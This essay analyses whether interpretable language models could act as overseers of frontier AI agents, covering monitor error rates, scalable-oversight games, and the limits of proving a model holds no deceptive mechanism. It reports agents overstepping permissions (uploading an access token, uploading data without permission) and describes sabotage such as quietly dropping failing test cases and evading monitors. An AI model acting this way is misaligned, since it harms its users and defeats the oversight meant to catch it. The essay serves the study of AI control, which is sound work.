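Noise favours simple models only when there is too little data to tell complicated patterns from chance. Predicting text may be noisy, because many different words could come next. Madsen and colleagues estimate that even unlimited computing power would leave their ordinary models with a loss of about 1.86, which corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of about 16 per cent. But a trillion tokens are probably enough to learn a great many complicated patterns, and larger language models do keep predicting better. *On the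 Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests that a problem probably has a large Rashomon set if very different algorithms do about equally well on it. Language fails this rough test, because decision trees and logistic regression predict text far worse than transformers.

A weaker version of the argument may still hold. Among large networks with the same loss, some could be much easier to read than others, even if none is simple. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites image-recognition networks built to be interpretable that were as accurate as unconstrained ones. Madsen and colleagues describe their training method as a way to restrict the Rashomon set. But the counting argument depends on there being a readable model close to every good one, and nobody has shown this for language. Training also has to be able to find the readable models.

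The opposing view starts from the fact that requiring interpretability rules out some models, so the best one left can fit the training data no better than the best model overall, and may fit it worse. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that interpretable designs typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. Their only citation for this is a 2024 paper that predates both the weight-sparse transformer and Steerling-8B. The reasoning about constraints is sound, but it doesn't establish the size of the loss, which was close to zero on FICO's borrower data.

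### Three measures of cost

Researchers can compare the loss of two models trained with the same computing power, the computing power that each needs to reach the same loss, or the test scores of two models of the same size. These measures can give very different impressions of the same design, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. In Madsen and colleagues' ordinary models that write one token after another, the lowest loss they could reach with computing power *C* followed the rule

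loss ∝ *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶

Doubling the computing power therefore reduced the loss by only about 4 per cent. A readable model whose loss is 5 per cent higher than an ordinary model's would need about 2.3 times the computing power to match it, since 1.05 raised to the power 1/0.06 is about 2.3. If its loss is 10 per cent higher, it would need almost 5 times as much. A readable model that needed 100 times the computing power to match an ordinary one would have a loss only 32 per cent higher when both used the same amount.

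Users care about test scores, but these are the hardest results to interpret. Two models with 8 billion parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text, and one developer may have made better choices than the other.

### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues' estimate of 100 to 1,000 is a ratio of computing power at equal ability, both for training a model and for using it. They also measured the tradeoff between ability and readability, defining readability by the average number of connections in the circuits for their 20 coding tasks. When they kept the number of weights fixed and allowed fewer to be nonzero, the circuits shrank but the model predicted code less well.

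Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both easier to read and better at prediction, because training had more positions to choose from for those weights. But a wider model takes more compute to run, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, and so harder to read.

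Much of the inefficiency of sparse models comes from the chips. An H100, a processor widely used for AI, does most of its arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers that the chip fetches from memory in one piece. The tensor cores can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip only about 60 trillion. When the nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix, there are no solid blocks to fetch. A program can still send the whole matrix to the tensor cores, but then 999 of every 1,000 multiplications in the sparsest models are by zero. It can instead multiply only the nonzero weights on the slower part of the chip, but Gao and colleagues found that this is faster only when fewer than about 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero.

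Skipping the zero weights helps less during training than when the model is used. At every step, the training program still computes a proposed change for each weight, including those at zero, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them. Much of a training step therefore needs as much computation and memory as it would in a dense model of the same width.

Gao and colleagues do not expect better hardware to remove the problem. A chip for sparse models would need wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, which takes up space that a chip for dense models can use for more arithmetic units.

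The estimate could still fall a long way. Gao and colleagues left most of the engineering undone so that they could change their experiments quickly, and many of their neurons become permanently inactive during training, which wastes computing power. Rudin's history of decision trees offers a precedent. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but he was grading a 1984 program that built them by rules of thumb. Newer programs search for the best small tree, and on many problems they find one that predicts as well as an opaque model. The training method may also explain some of the sparse models' poor performance. Yan and colleagues have already reduced the computing power needed for training by converting a finished dense model, though only about two thirds of their weights were zero.

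### The cost of a concept layer

Madsen and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two pairs of model families, and the families in each pair differed only in whether they had a concept layer. One pair wrote a token at a time, and the other filled in blocks of text, as Steerling-8B does. For each family, they chose four computing budgets, trained models of four to six sizes at each budget, and estimated which size would give the lowest loss. They concluded that a concept layer adds a small penalty that stays the same as models scale up.

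The offset they describe is a change in the exponent that relates loss to computing power. The exponent went from −0.060 to −0.070 in the first pair and from −0.053 to −0.072 in the second. Because the exponents differ, the gap in loss changes with scale, and here it narrows as the models grow. Madsen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the list of 33,732 concepts, which stays the same size as the model grows. The concept layer holds about 89 per cent of the parameters when the transformer has only 10 million, about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B, and would hold less than 1 per cent in a frontier model. Their formula for arithmetic per token implies an overhead of about 3 per cent for Steerling-8B.

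This is good evidence that the loss of capability does not grow quickly, but it covers a narrow range. Madsen and colleagues say the comparison spans three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50. The models with and without concepts overlap over only about a factor of 10. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, but it has no matching model without a concept layer.

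Its loss was 2.72, compared with the 2.61 predicted from the small concept models. The error is only 4 per cent, but at the rates above it equals the effect of roughly doubling the computing power. The fitted curves also imply that, with unlimited computing power, the token-by-token models would reach a loss of 1.19 with a concept layer and 1.86 without one. At least one of these limits must be wrong, because a concept layer cannot make text more predictable, though their uncertainty ranges overlap.

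All four of Madsen and colleagues' interpretability measures improved with computing power. Larger models were better at recognising concepts and at keeping named and unnamed ones separate, while more training text brought the concepts' vectors closer to their names. Steerling-8B fell slightly short of the forecast on two measures. Its concept layer supplied 88 per cent of the score instead of the predicted 92, and the match between names and vectors rated 3.77 out of 5 instead of 3.87. All four measures concern the concept layer, so they cannot show whether the dense transformer beneath it becomes easier or harder to understand as it grows.

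Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of the average on standard tests for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. The first column of scores below averages seven tests taken before instruction training, and the second averages six taken afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
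| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The average covers a wide range of results. Steerling-8B beat two older models but trailed the best model by almost 16 points. After instruction training, it scored about 26 per cent below the average of the others.

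The concept layer may have had little to do with these gaps. Steerling-8B had less computing power, and its developers made mistakes that could happen with any new design. They blanked out too many tokens late in the main training run, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. After a further 150 billion tokens of better-chosen text, MMLU rose from 30 to 46 per cent and a test of school mathematics from 14 to 44. Measuring how much of the remaining gap comes from the concept layer would require training an otherwise identical model without it.

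### Why the two costs differ

Gao and colleagues restrict nearly every weight in the model, so a reader can in principle follow a computation from the first layer to the last. Madsen and colleagues leave the transformer dense and make only the final step readable. Because of the remainder, their concept layer also leaves the prediction unchanged, and it loses little capability partly because it changes so little.

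Madsen and colleagues trained a model with a transformer of about 1.5 billion parameters and no remainder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, it levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the version with a remainder. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers could not tell how this loss of ability would grow with scale. Removing the remainder would still leave the transformer beneath the concepts as opaque as before.

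The smaller designs loosely fit the same pattern. Codebooks, for example, which restrict what attention heads can pass on, noticeably reduced accuracy. But there are too few designs to show how much capability models generally lose by being readable, and the sparse models' large disadvantage comes from the way today's chips work as well as from their readability.

### How many years behind the frontier?

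A cost multiple is easier to judge as a delay. Suppose a readable model needs *m* times the computing power of an ordinary model of equal ability, and the largest training budgets grow by a factor of *g* each year. A developer who spends today's largest budget on a readable model gets the ability of an ordinary model trained with 1/*m* of that budget. The largest budgets were that size *t* years ago, where *gᵗ* = *m*, so

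*t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

If budgets grow fourfold a year, a 100-fold cost puts the readable model 4.61 / 1.39, or about 3.3 years, behind. A 1,000-fold cost puts it about 5 years behind. Fourfold growth is an assumption, and the delay depends heavily on it:

| Cost multiple *m* | Years behind at *g* = 2.5 | Years behind at *g* = 4 | Years behind at *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
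| 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The last column might apply if *g* included better training methods as well as larger budgets, and if readable models benefited equally from those methods. Even a concept layer that doubled the computing power a model needs would delay it by less than a year at any of these rates.

For sparse models the formula is probably too generous, because it assumes that somebody will spend a full frontier budget on one. If a developer spent 1 per cent of that budget on a model with a 100-fold cost, the combined handicap would be 10,000-fold, or 6.6 years at fourfold annual growth. The formula also assumes that the multiple stays the same at sizes nobody has tried. Even Gao and colleagues aim only for the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

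### Paying again with every use

Developers pay to train an overseer once, but they pay to run it every time it reads something. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI agents to help it read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Using equally capable sparse models that cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to run would have raised that to between $40 million and $400 million. A 3 per cent overhead, like that of Steerling-8B's concept layer, would have added about $12,000.

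A developer could save money by using a cheap, opaque monitor to choose what the readable overseer reviews. The overseer would then never review an attack that the monitor had missed.

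## How capable must an overseer be?

An interpretable model several years behind the frontier could still be a useful overseer, because it does not have to do the work it checks. How far behind it can be depends mostly on what it has to recognise and how rarely that occurs.

### Why a weaker overseer might be enough

Checking an answer can take much less ability than finding it. Computers may be unable to find the prime factors of a very large number, but anyone who can multiply can confirm them. Some harmful actions are just as easy to recognise. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its coding agents went further than their users intended. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub to an internal computing cluster. An overseer could see that this was wrong without being able to write the software the agent was working on.

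An overseer may also be able to read the agent's written reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult tests, but the measure does not cover models trying to hide something. Written reasoning is most informative when a task needs more steps than the model can do internally, as *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found again in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

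An overseer can send difficult cases to people, but this helps only if they pay attention. Hyrax, a software website, reports a test connected with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while an AI classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more requests.

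### When checking means doing the work

Suppose an agent writes code for an experiment to test whether a new model is safe. One line discards "corrupted" test cases, which happen to be the ones the new model fails. The line looks like ordinary data cleaning. Only someone who knows what the files should contain, and why the experiment needs them, could tell that it ruins the result. To approve the code, the overseer must also conclude that nothing is wrong anywhere in it, which is much harder than confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out.

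In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models catch each other's mistakes. Fifteen models judged one another's answers and their own to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without an answer key. In mathematics, the open model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions looked sound.

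The models often checked an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. On hard problems, 39 per cent of their wrongful rejections involved a mistake in their own solution. Checking can be easier than solving, but a model that checks this way gains little from that. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the overseer's ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so a stronger overseer was hardly better than a weak one.

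*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on more recent models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions, and 107 of the 237 solutions contained a mistake. Eight models then judged whether each solution was sound, without seeing the correct answer. The table shows five of these judges. The last column is the average of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

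| Overseer | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 60% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 84% |

The weaker overseers were close to guessing. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of the solutions, missed almost a quarter of the flawed ones. On average, the eight models identified the first false step in only 26 per cent of flawed solutions. Some of these apparent errors may be due to incorrect reference labels, because the physicists and AI models that prepared them agreed only 79 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained a mistake.

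Telling the overseers the correct answer raised their average accuracy from 64 to 80 per cent, mainly because they could compare it with each solution's conclusion. They showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a mistake in the reasoning. Successful sabotage would look more like these solutions, with an acceptable result but a fault in the work.

The researchers also took solutions with wrong answers and told the overseers the answers were correct. Claude Fable 5 then flagged 19 per cent of them, compared with 83 per cent when it was given no answer. METR's analysis agents made a similar mistake when they accepted the approval of "the board". Greater ability did not protect the overseers from a false assurance, and an explanation showing how much the assurance affected their judgements would be valuable.

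### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Physics mistakes are accidental. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied models that were trying to get past an overseer. They set up four games between an attacker and a guard:

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one.
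- In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the guard looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

Many models played both roles, and each received one rating as a guard, *G*, and another as an attacker, *A*. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which

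chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *G*)/400))

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. When two models there are 400 points apart, people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 10 times in 11. The researchers expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, then level off once extra ability no longer helps.

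In the games Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better guards but hardly better attackers. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved quickly with capability, while guards barely improved. More capable attackers succeeded more often there because more of their backdoors worked, and the working backdoors were no harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the attacker were 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames. The Debate figure is barely better than chance, because a judge who chose at random would be right half the time.

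These estimates already assume the best use of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply: three steps that each work 90 per cent of the time all succeed only 73 per cent of the time. A chain helps when overseers have the advantage over attackers of equal ability, but adding steps generally makes oversight worse when attackers have the advantage.

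Daniel Filan's hope that one verified model could help verify another depends on such a chain. If only the first overseer were readable, people would not know how the later ones worked and would trust them because another model had approved them.

The games are much simpler than real oversight. The attackers were following instructions to deceive, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The exact percentages therefore mean little for real systems. The contrast between games is more useful because it suggests developers should look for oversight tasks where extra ability helps the guard more than the attacker.

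### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a skilled overseer can be useless if harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. An overseer that catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will catch 9 or 10 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the overseer catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

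*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

In this example, about 1 alarm in 1,050 is real. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than 100 working days to check them all. If that person became as inattentive as the tired testers of Claude Code and recognised only 5 per cent of the real alarms, they would stop about one harmful action in 20.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, the same overseer raises only 100 false alarms. About 1 alarm in 12 is real, and one person can review all the alarms in a day. Raising the catch rate from 95 to 100 per cent would make far less difference, because the overseer would catch an average of only 0.5 more harmful actions.

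An overseer needs broad ability to keep its false-alarm rate low. Many false alarms will come from harmless actions that look odd, such as deleting a thousand files at the user's request. The overseer has to know a lot about ordinary work to recognize these as harmless.

In practice, Claude Code uses a classifier to check the agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that most individual and team subscribers would get it automatically. According to the website gu-log (2026), Anthropic found that a quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding a second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. At these rates, the full system would catch about 8 of the 10 harmful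 actions in the example above and raise 4,000 false alarms. With only 52 cases, its true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

Error rates also depend on which actions the overseer reviews. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that used four routine tasks, such as deleting old branches of code and restarting services. The testers varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The classifier missed 115 of the 142 actions (81 per cent) it should have stopped and wrongly flagged 19.8 per cent of the others.

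OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents seems to have a much lower false-alarm rate. The news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor read tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by employees deliberately testing it. Even if every alert had been false, the false-alarm rate would be at most about 0.01 per cent of sessions. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but nobody knows how many cases both missed. It also runs on one of OpenAI's strongest models, so its results are evidence of what a capable overseer can do but provide little evidence about a weak one.

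### How the readable models compare

OpenAI's weight-sparse models are nowhere near this level. Having learned only from short stretches of Python, they could not follow an agent's log.

Steerling-8B can at least read ordinary text. It scored 46 per cent on the MMLU knowledge exam, where guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the exam in 2020. By this rough measure, the interpretable GPT-3 that Leo Gao and colleagues hope to build would be about as capable as Steerling-8B. Its advantage would be that people could read more than the last step of its computation.

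Both are far below the frontier. Yeadon and colleagues describe MMLU as largely saturated. They used physics questions from a much harder exam, and GPT-5.5 and its two rivals still reached the right answer 65 per cent of the time. The strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are more capable again. Qwen3-32B is much stronger than GPT-3, but it did little better than guessing when it judged the reasoning of GPT-5.5 and its rivals. The gap between a GPT-3-level overseer and a current frontier model is almost certainly wider than 400 points, the gap at which Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of around 10 per cent in three of their four games.

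The estimated delay of roughly three to five years for sparse models would be easier to accept. A readable model as capable as a 2022 or 2023 frontier model could understand most of an agent's everyday actions. But nobody has built one, and it would still struggle with research code written by a model several years ahead of it.

### Jobs for a narrow overseer

A weak overseer can do a job well if the job requires knowing only a few things. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a model. The system runs an agent in an isolated environment and records every program it starts, every file it opens and every host it contacts. If an agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, the agent's own log may show only a single command, but the recording shows both the reading and the upload. The rules detected four of five categories of attack and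 raised no false alarms in 50 runs.

Anyone can read such rules, and the agent cannot get around them by persuasion. Bühler and colleagues describe a real incident in which an OpenAI agent uploaded data to a public website without permission, just to get a link that its browser tool could cite. A rule that allows only approved hosts would have blocked the upload, whatever the agent's reasons. However, fifty runs without a false alarm rule out only false-alarm rates above about 6 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 such runs.

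Classifying one kind of content is another narrow job, and a small readable model could plausibly do it now. It might flag requests for help with a particular weapon, or passwords in outgoing messages. The developer can collect examples of both kinds, and the right answer rarely depends on what the agent is trying to achieve.

Judging whether a change to research code is honest is different, because the overseer needs to know the experiment's purpose, how such experiments are usually done and how they can go wrong, which is most of what the agent needs to know. The stolen-password case lies in between. Recognising a password is easy, but deciding whether "the board" had the authority to approve its use takes some understanding of how organisations work.

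### Tests of readable models as overseers

Nobody appears to have published a test of a weight-sparse transformer or Steerling-8B as an overseer of another AI system. Madsen and colleagues evaluated Steerling-8B's explanations, its response to steering and its general ability. Sun and colleagues came closer with a chatbot built to detect harmful requests, but those requests were from users rather than an AI trying to evade detection.

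The nearest thing to a tested overseer is a reward model, which scores another model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one called SARM. They kept the lower half of a Llama 3 model and passed its activations at the last token through a sparse autoencoder. The score is a weighted sum of the resulting features:

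score = ∑ᵢ *zᵢwᵢ*

Here *zᵢ* is the activation of feature *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. The autoencoder is part of the computation, so a reader can see what each feature contributed and change its weight. On RewardBench 2, a test of whether a model prefers the better answer, SARM scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for a larger, ordinary reward model based on Llama. On the safety questions, however, SARM scored 91.3, below several ordinary reward models that scored between 92 and 98.

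SARM is good evidence that a readable final step need not make a judge worse, but weaker evidence that people can understand the judge. GPT-4o named the features, and one that it described in terms of ethics and privacy was also active on a stock line inviting the user to ask more questions. The half of Llama that computes the features is also still dense.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, used ten named concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty and safety. Their small study was mainly about choosing which concept labels to collect first, but it also illustrates why a model with named concepts still has to be capable. A high value for "correctness" means that the model judged an answer to be correct, and that judgment is only reliable if the model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

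Guardrails, which block unsafe prompts before a model answers them, are closer to the narrow jobs above. *ConceptGuard* (2025) describes readable rules based on features linked to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It is a proof of concept that reads one point in the model's first block. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small model that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and marks words to explain the label. Separate classifiers choose the label and the words, so the marked words may not have determined the label.

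The shortage of tests is common in interpretability research. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that researchers seldom try their methods on practical tasks or compare them with simpler alternatives, partly because journals and conferences reward new methods more than useful demonstrations. They cite a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. A fair test of a readable overseer would give the same agent logs to it and to an ordinary model that costs as much to run, then compare what each missed.

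## How much of a model must be understood before it can be relied on?

Even if a readable model were capable enough to oversee others, people would rarely understand all of it. Gao and colleagues can draw the whole circuit their model uses to close a string, and Madsen and colleagues can list the concepts behind a single word from Steerling-8B, but both leave most of their model's computation unexplained. Whether partial understanding is enough depends on which failures it can rule out.

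### Degrees of understanding

The weakest kind of understanding is being able to predict behaviour. Someone who has watched an overseer read thousands of logs may know that it usually flags mass deletions and passes routine updates. This knowledge rules out frequent failures on familiar inputs, but not rare failures or failures on inputs an attacker has chosen.

Identifying what drove one output requires more understanding. A reader who sees that "management approval" outweighed "credential theft" knows why the overseer passed that log and can rule out certain bad reasons for the verdict. However, the reader may still not know how the overseer will judge the next log. For example, a program might classify each log by copying the label of the most similar log in its memory. Anyone could explain a single verdict by pointing to the stored log, but nobody could say how the program will treat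 new logs in general without going through the whole memory.

Explaining the circuit for a task helps people predict how a model will handle new inputs, as when Gao and colleagues predicted their model's error on long nested lists. People can then rule out failures caused by the circuit's own steps, but another part of the model could still interfere, for example when a log contains a particular phrase.

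To find such a part, researchers would have to describe most of the model over all inputs, without starting from a task. A fair check is to pick parts at random, since researchers will naturally pick the clear ones. Leo Gao acknowledges in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that randomly selected neurons and connections in his team's sparse models are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits it isolated. Even if most parts were described well, the model could still fail because of a part nobody had described, or because of how parts that each make sense alone work in combination.

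The most demanding standard is that people can replace the model with its explanation. They write a program from the explanation and run it in place of the model. If its verdicts are equally good, no overlooked mechanism can affect them, because the program contains only what people wrote down. The program may still accept approval from "the board", but the rule that makes it do so is somewhere in its text. That rule could be hard to find in a long program, such as the learned one of more than 2,000 lines.

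### How many single weights can be described?

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, published by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim in July 2026, gives the best measurement of how far anyone has got in describing a model's parts over all inputs. The researchers took single nonzero weights from the MLPs of four small models and studied when each one matters. Two of the models were sparse: one of OpenAI's coding models, with about 99 per cent of its weights at zero, and a model trained on simple stories, with about 98 per cent. The other two were a dense version of the story model and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

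For each weight, a program set the weight to zero and recorded where in a large text the model's predictions changed most. It showed those places, with eight tokens on either side, to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions as candidate descriptions. One function, for instance, returned "true" whenever the current token was "import" or "from".

The program then tested each function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function returned "true". If *L*₀ is the intact model's loss, *L*₁ its loss without the weight, and *L*ᵩ its loss with the weight restored only in the predicted places, then

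recovery = 1 − (*L*ᵩ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and that restoring it only where the function returns "true" cuts the rise to 0.0001. That is a recovery of 75 per cent, just enough to pass. The program also restored the weight only where the function returned "false", and this had to recover no more than 25 per cent. A function that returned "true" more than half the time failed automatically because it was considered too broad to explain anything.

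The last step was to score the best function on text that the language model had not seen. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed on one new text, and the percentage that passed a stricter test, in which the average score over ten new texts had to be clearly better than chance.

| Model | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding model | 35.3 | 15.0 |
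| Sparse story model | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense story model | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches neither column. The abstract of a version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, in line with the single check. The stricter figures are more reliable, because much of the dense models' apparent success came from a lucky choice of text. They also make the advantage of sparse models look larger.

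In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strict test. The descriptions also included detail that a label for a whole neuron would leave out. For example, one neuron in the story model seemed to detect speech verbs. Some of its weights raised its activity for words like "whispered", and others lowered it for words like "thought" and "believed".

The true share of describable weights may be higher, since short functions that look at nearby tokens cannot express ideas such as "this refers to a person". One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could look only at the current token, and +0.83 when they could look back eight tokens. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the share of weights that passed by up to 30 percentage points, although the share was always higher for sparse models.

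Passing the test, however, shows only a limited understanding of a weight. A weight can pass with a quarter of its effect unexplained, and its description specifies when the weight matters but not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also drew their new texts from the same source as the old ones, so they did not test whether the descriptions hold on unfamiliar inputs, where an overseer is most likely to fail.

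The results also show that the percentage of weights explained depends heavily on whether it includes weights fixed at zero, which do nothing and need no explanation. If the strict rate held throughout the coding model, 99.15 per cent of its weights would count as explained with the zeros included, but only 15 per cent without them.

### Proving a negative

Amodei hopes that interpretability will become something like a highly accurate MRI scan that fully reveals a model's workings. Neel Nanda used to believe that this was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but in his 2025 essay on finding deceptive AI he argues that it probably is not. One of his main reasons is that researchers can find evidence for a mechanism they suspect, but showing that a model contains no mechanism for deception is much harder, because they may have missed it. He does not know whether they would need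 to understand 90 per cent or 99.99 per cent of the model to rule one out.

A little arithmetic shows how much a clean inspection is worth. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that an overseer contains a harmful mechanism, and let *s* be the probability that the inspection would find it if it were there. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism exists is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

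If the probability *p* of a hidden mechanism is 10 per cent, an inspection that can detect half of all such mechanisms and finds none lowers it only to about 5 per cent. Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Lowering the probability of a hidden mechanism to 0.1 per cent would take an inspection that can detect about 99.1 per cent of them.

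Nobody knows *s*, and the share of the model that researchers have explained is a poor substitute for it. A harmful mechanism might be easier to find than most, or it might be in the part that is hard to explain. Nanda thinks models have some clean structure and a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviour. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean structure, but he can't be sure.

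His concerns about superposition and about errors in the tools for inspecting finished models apply less to interpretable-by-design models, because sparsity reduces both problems. The long tail is still a problem, since 85 per cent of the sparse coding model's nonzero weights failed the strict test. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that inspectors misread it.

He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, because finding one clear mechanism would be enough. People could therefore learn enough from an inspection to reject an overseer long before they could learn enough to rely on one.

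A commenter on the essay proposed a lower standard than a full inventory. Developers would need only enough insight to tell whether the level of deception was high and rising or low and falling from one model to the next. This might guide research, but a trend is not enough for someone deciding whether to accept an overseer's verdicts today. Measuring the trend would also require a detector that still works when a model is deceptive.

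### Running only the part that people understand

Another commenter suggested that researchers who understand 99.9 per cent of a model could run just what they understand of it, leaving out the 0.1 per cent that might contain a deceptive mechanism. If the resulting system is capable enough, it could automate research or serve as a trusted overseer while people work on understanding the rest.

Nobody then has to show that the missing 0.1 per cent is harmless, because it no longer runs. The proposal amounts to replacing the model with its explanation. Its success depends on whether the extracted part keeps the model's ability and whether people really understand that part.

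The answer about ability depends on what the 99.9 per cent measures. If it counts weights, it means very little, because 99.9 per cent of the weights in OpenAI's sparsest models are zero. Someone could "understand" that share, leave out the rest, and have no working model. If it measures prediction, so that the extracted part's loss is only 0.1 per cent higher than the full model's, the difference would hardly matter. By the scaling rule that Madsen and colleagues found for ordinary models, it is equivalent to training with about 2 per cent less computing power.

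Researchers are far from that figure. Someone replying to the proposal wrote that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. A participant in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* had also argued that current work fails to explain much of models' performance, though another did not find this obvious. Sparse circuits have since improved matters, but each can work in isolation only on its own small task. Steerling-8B without its remainder is a partial precedent at a useful size, though it still runs the dense transformer beneath its concepts.

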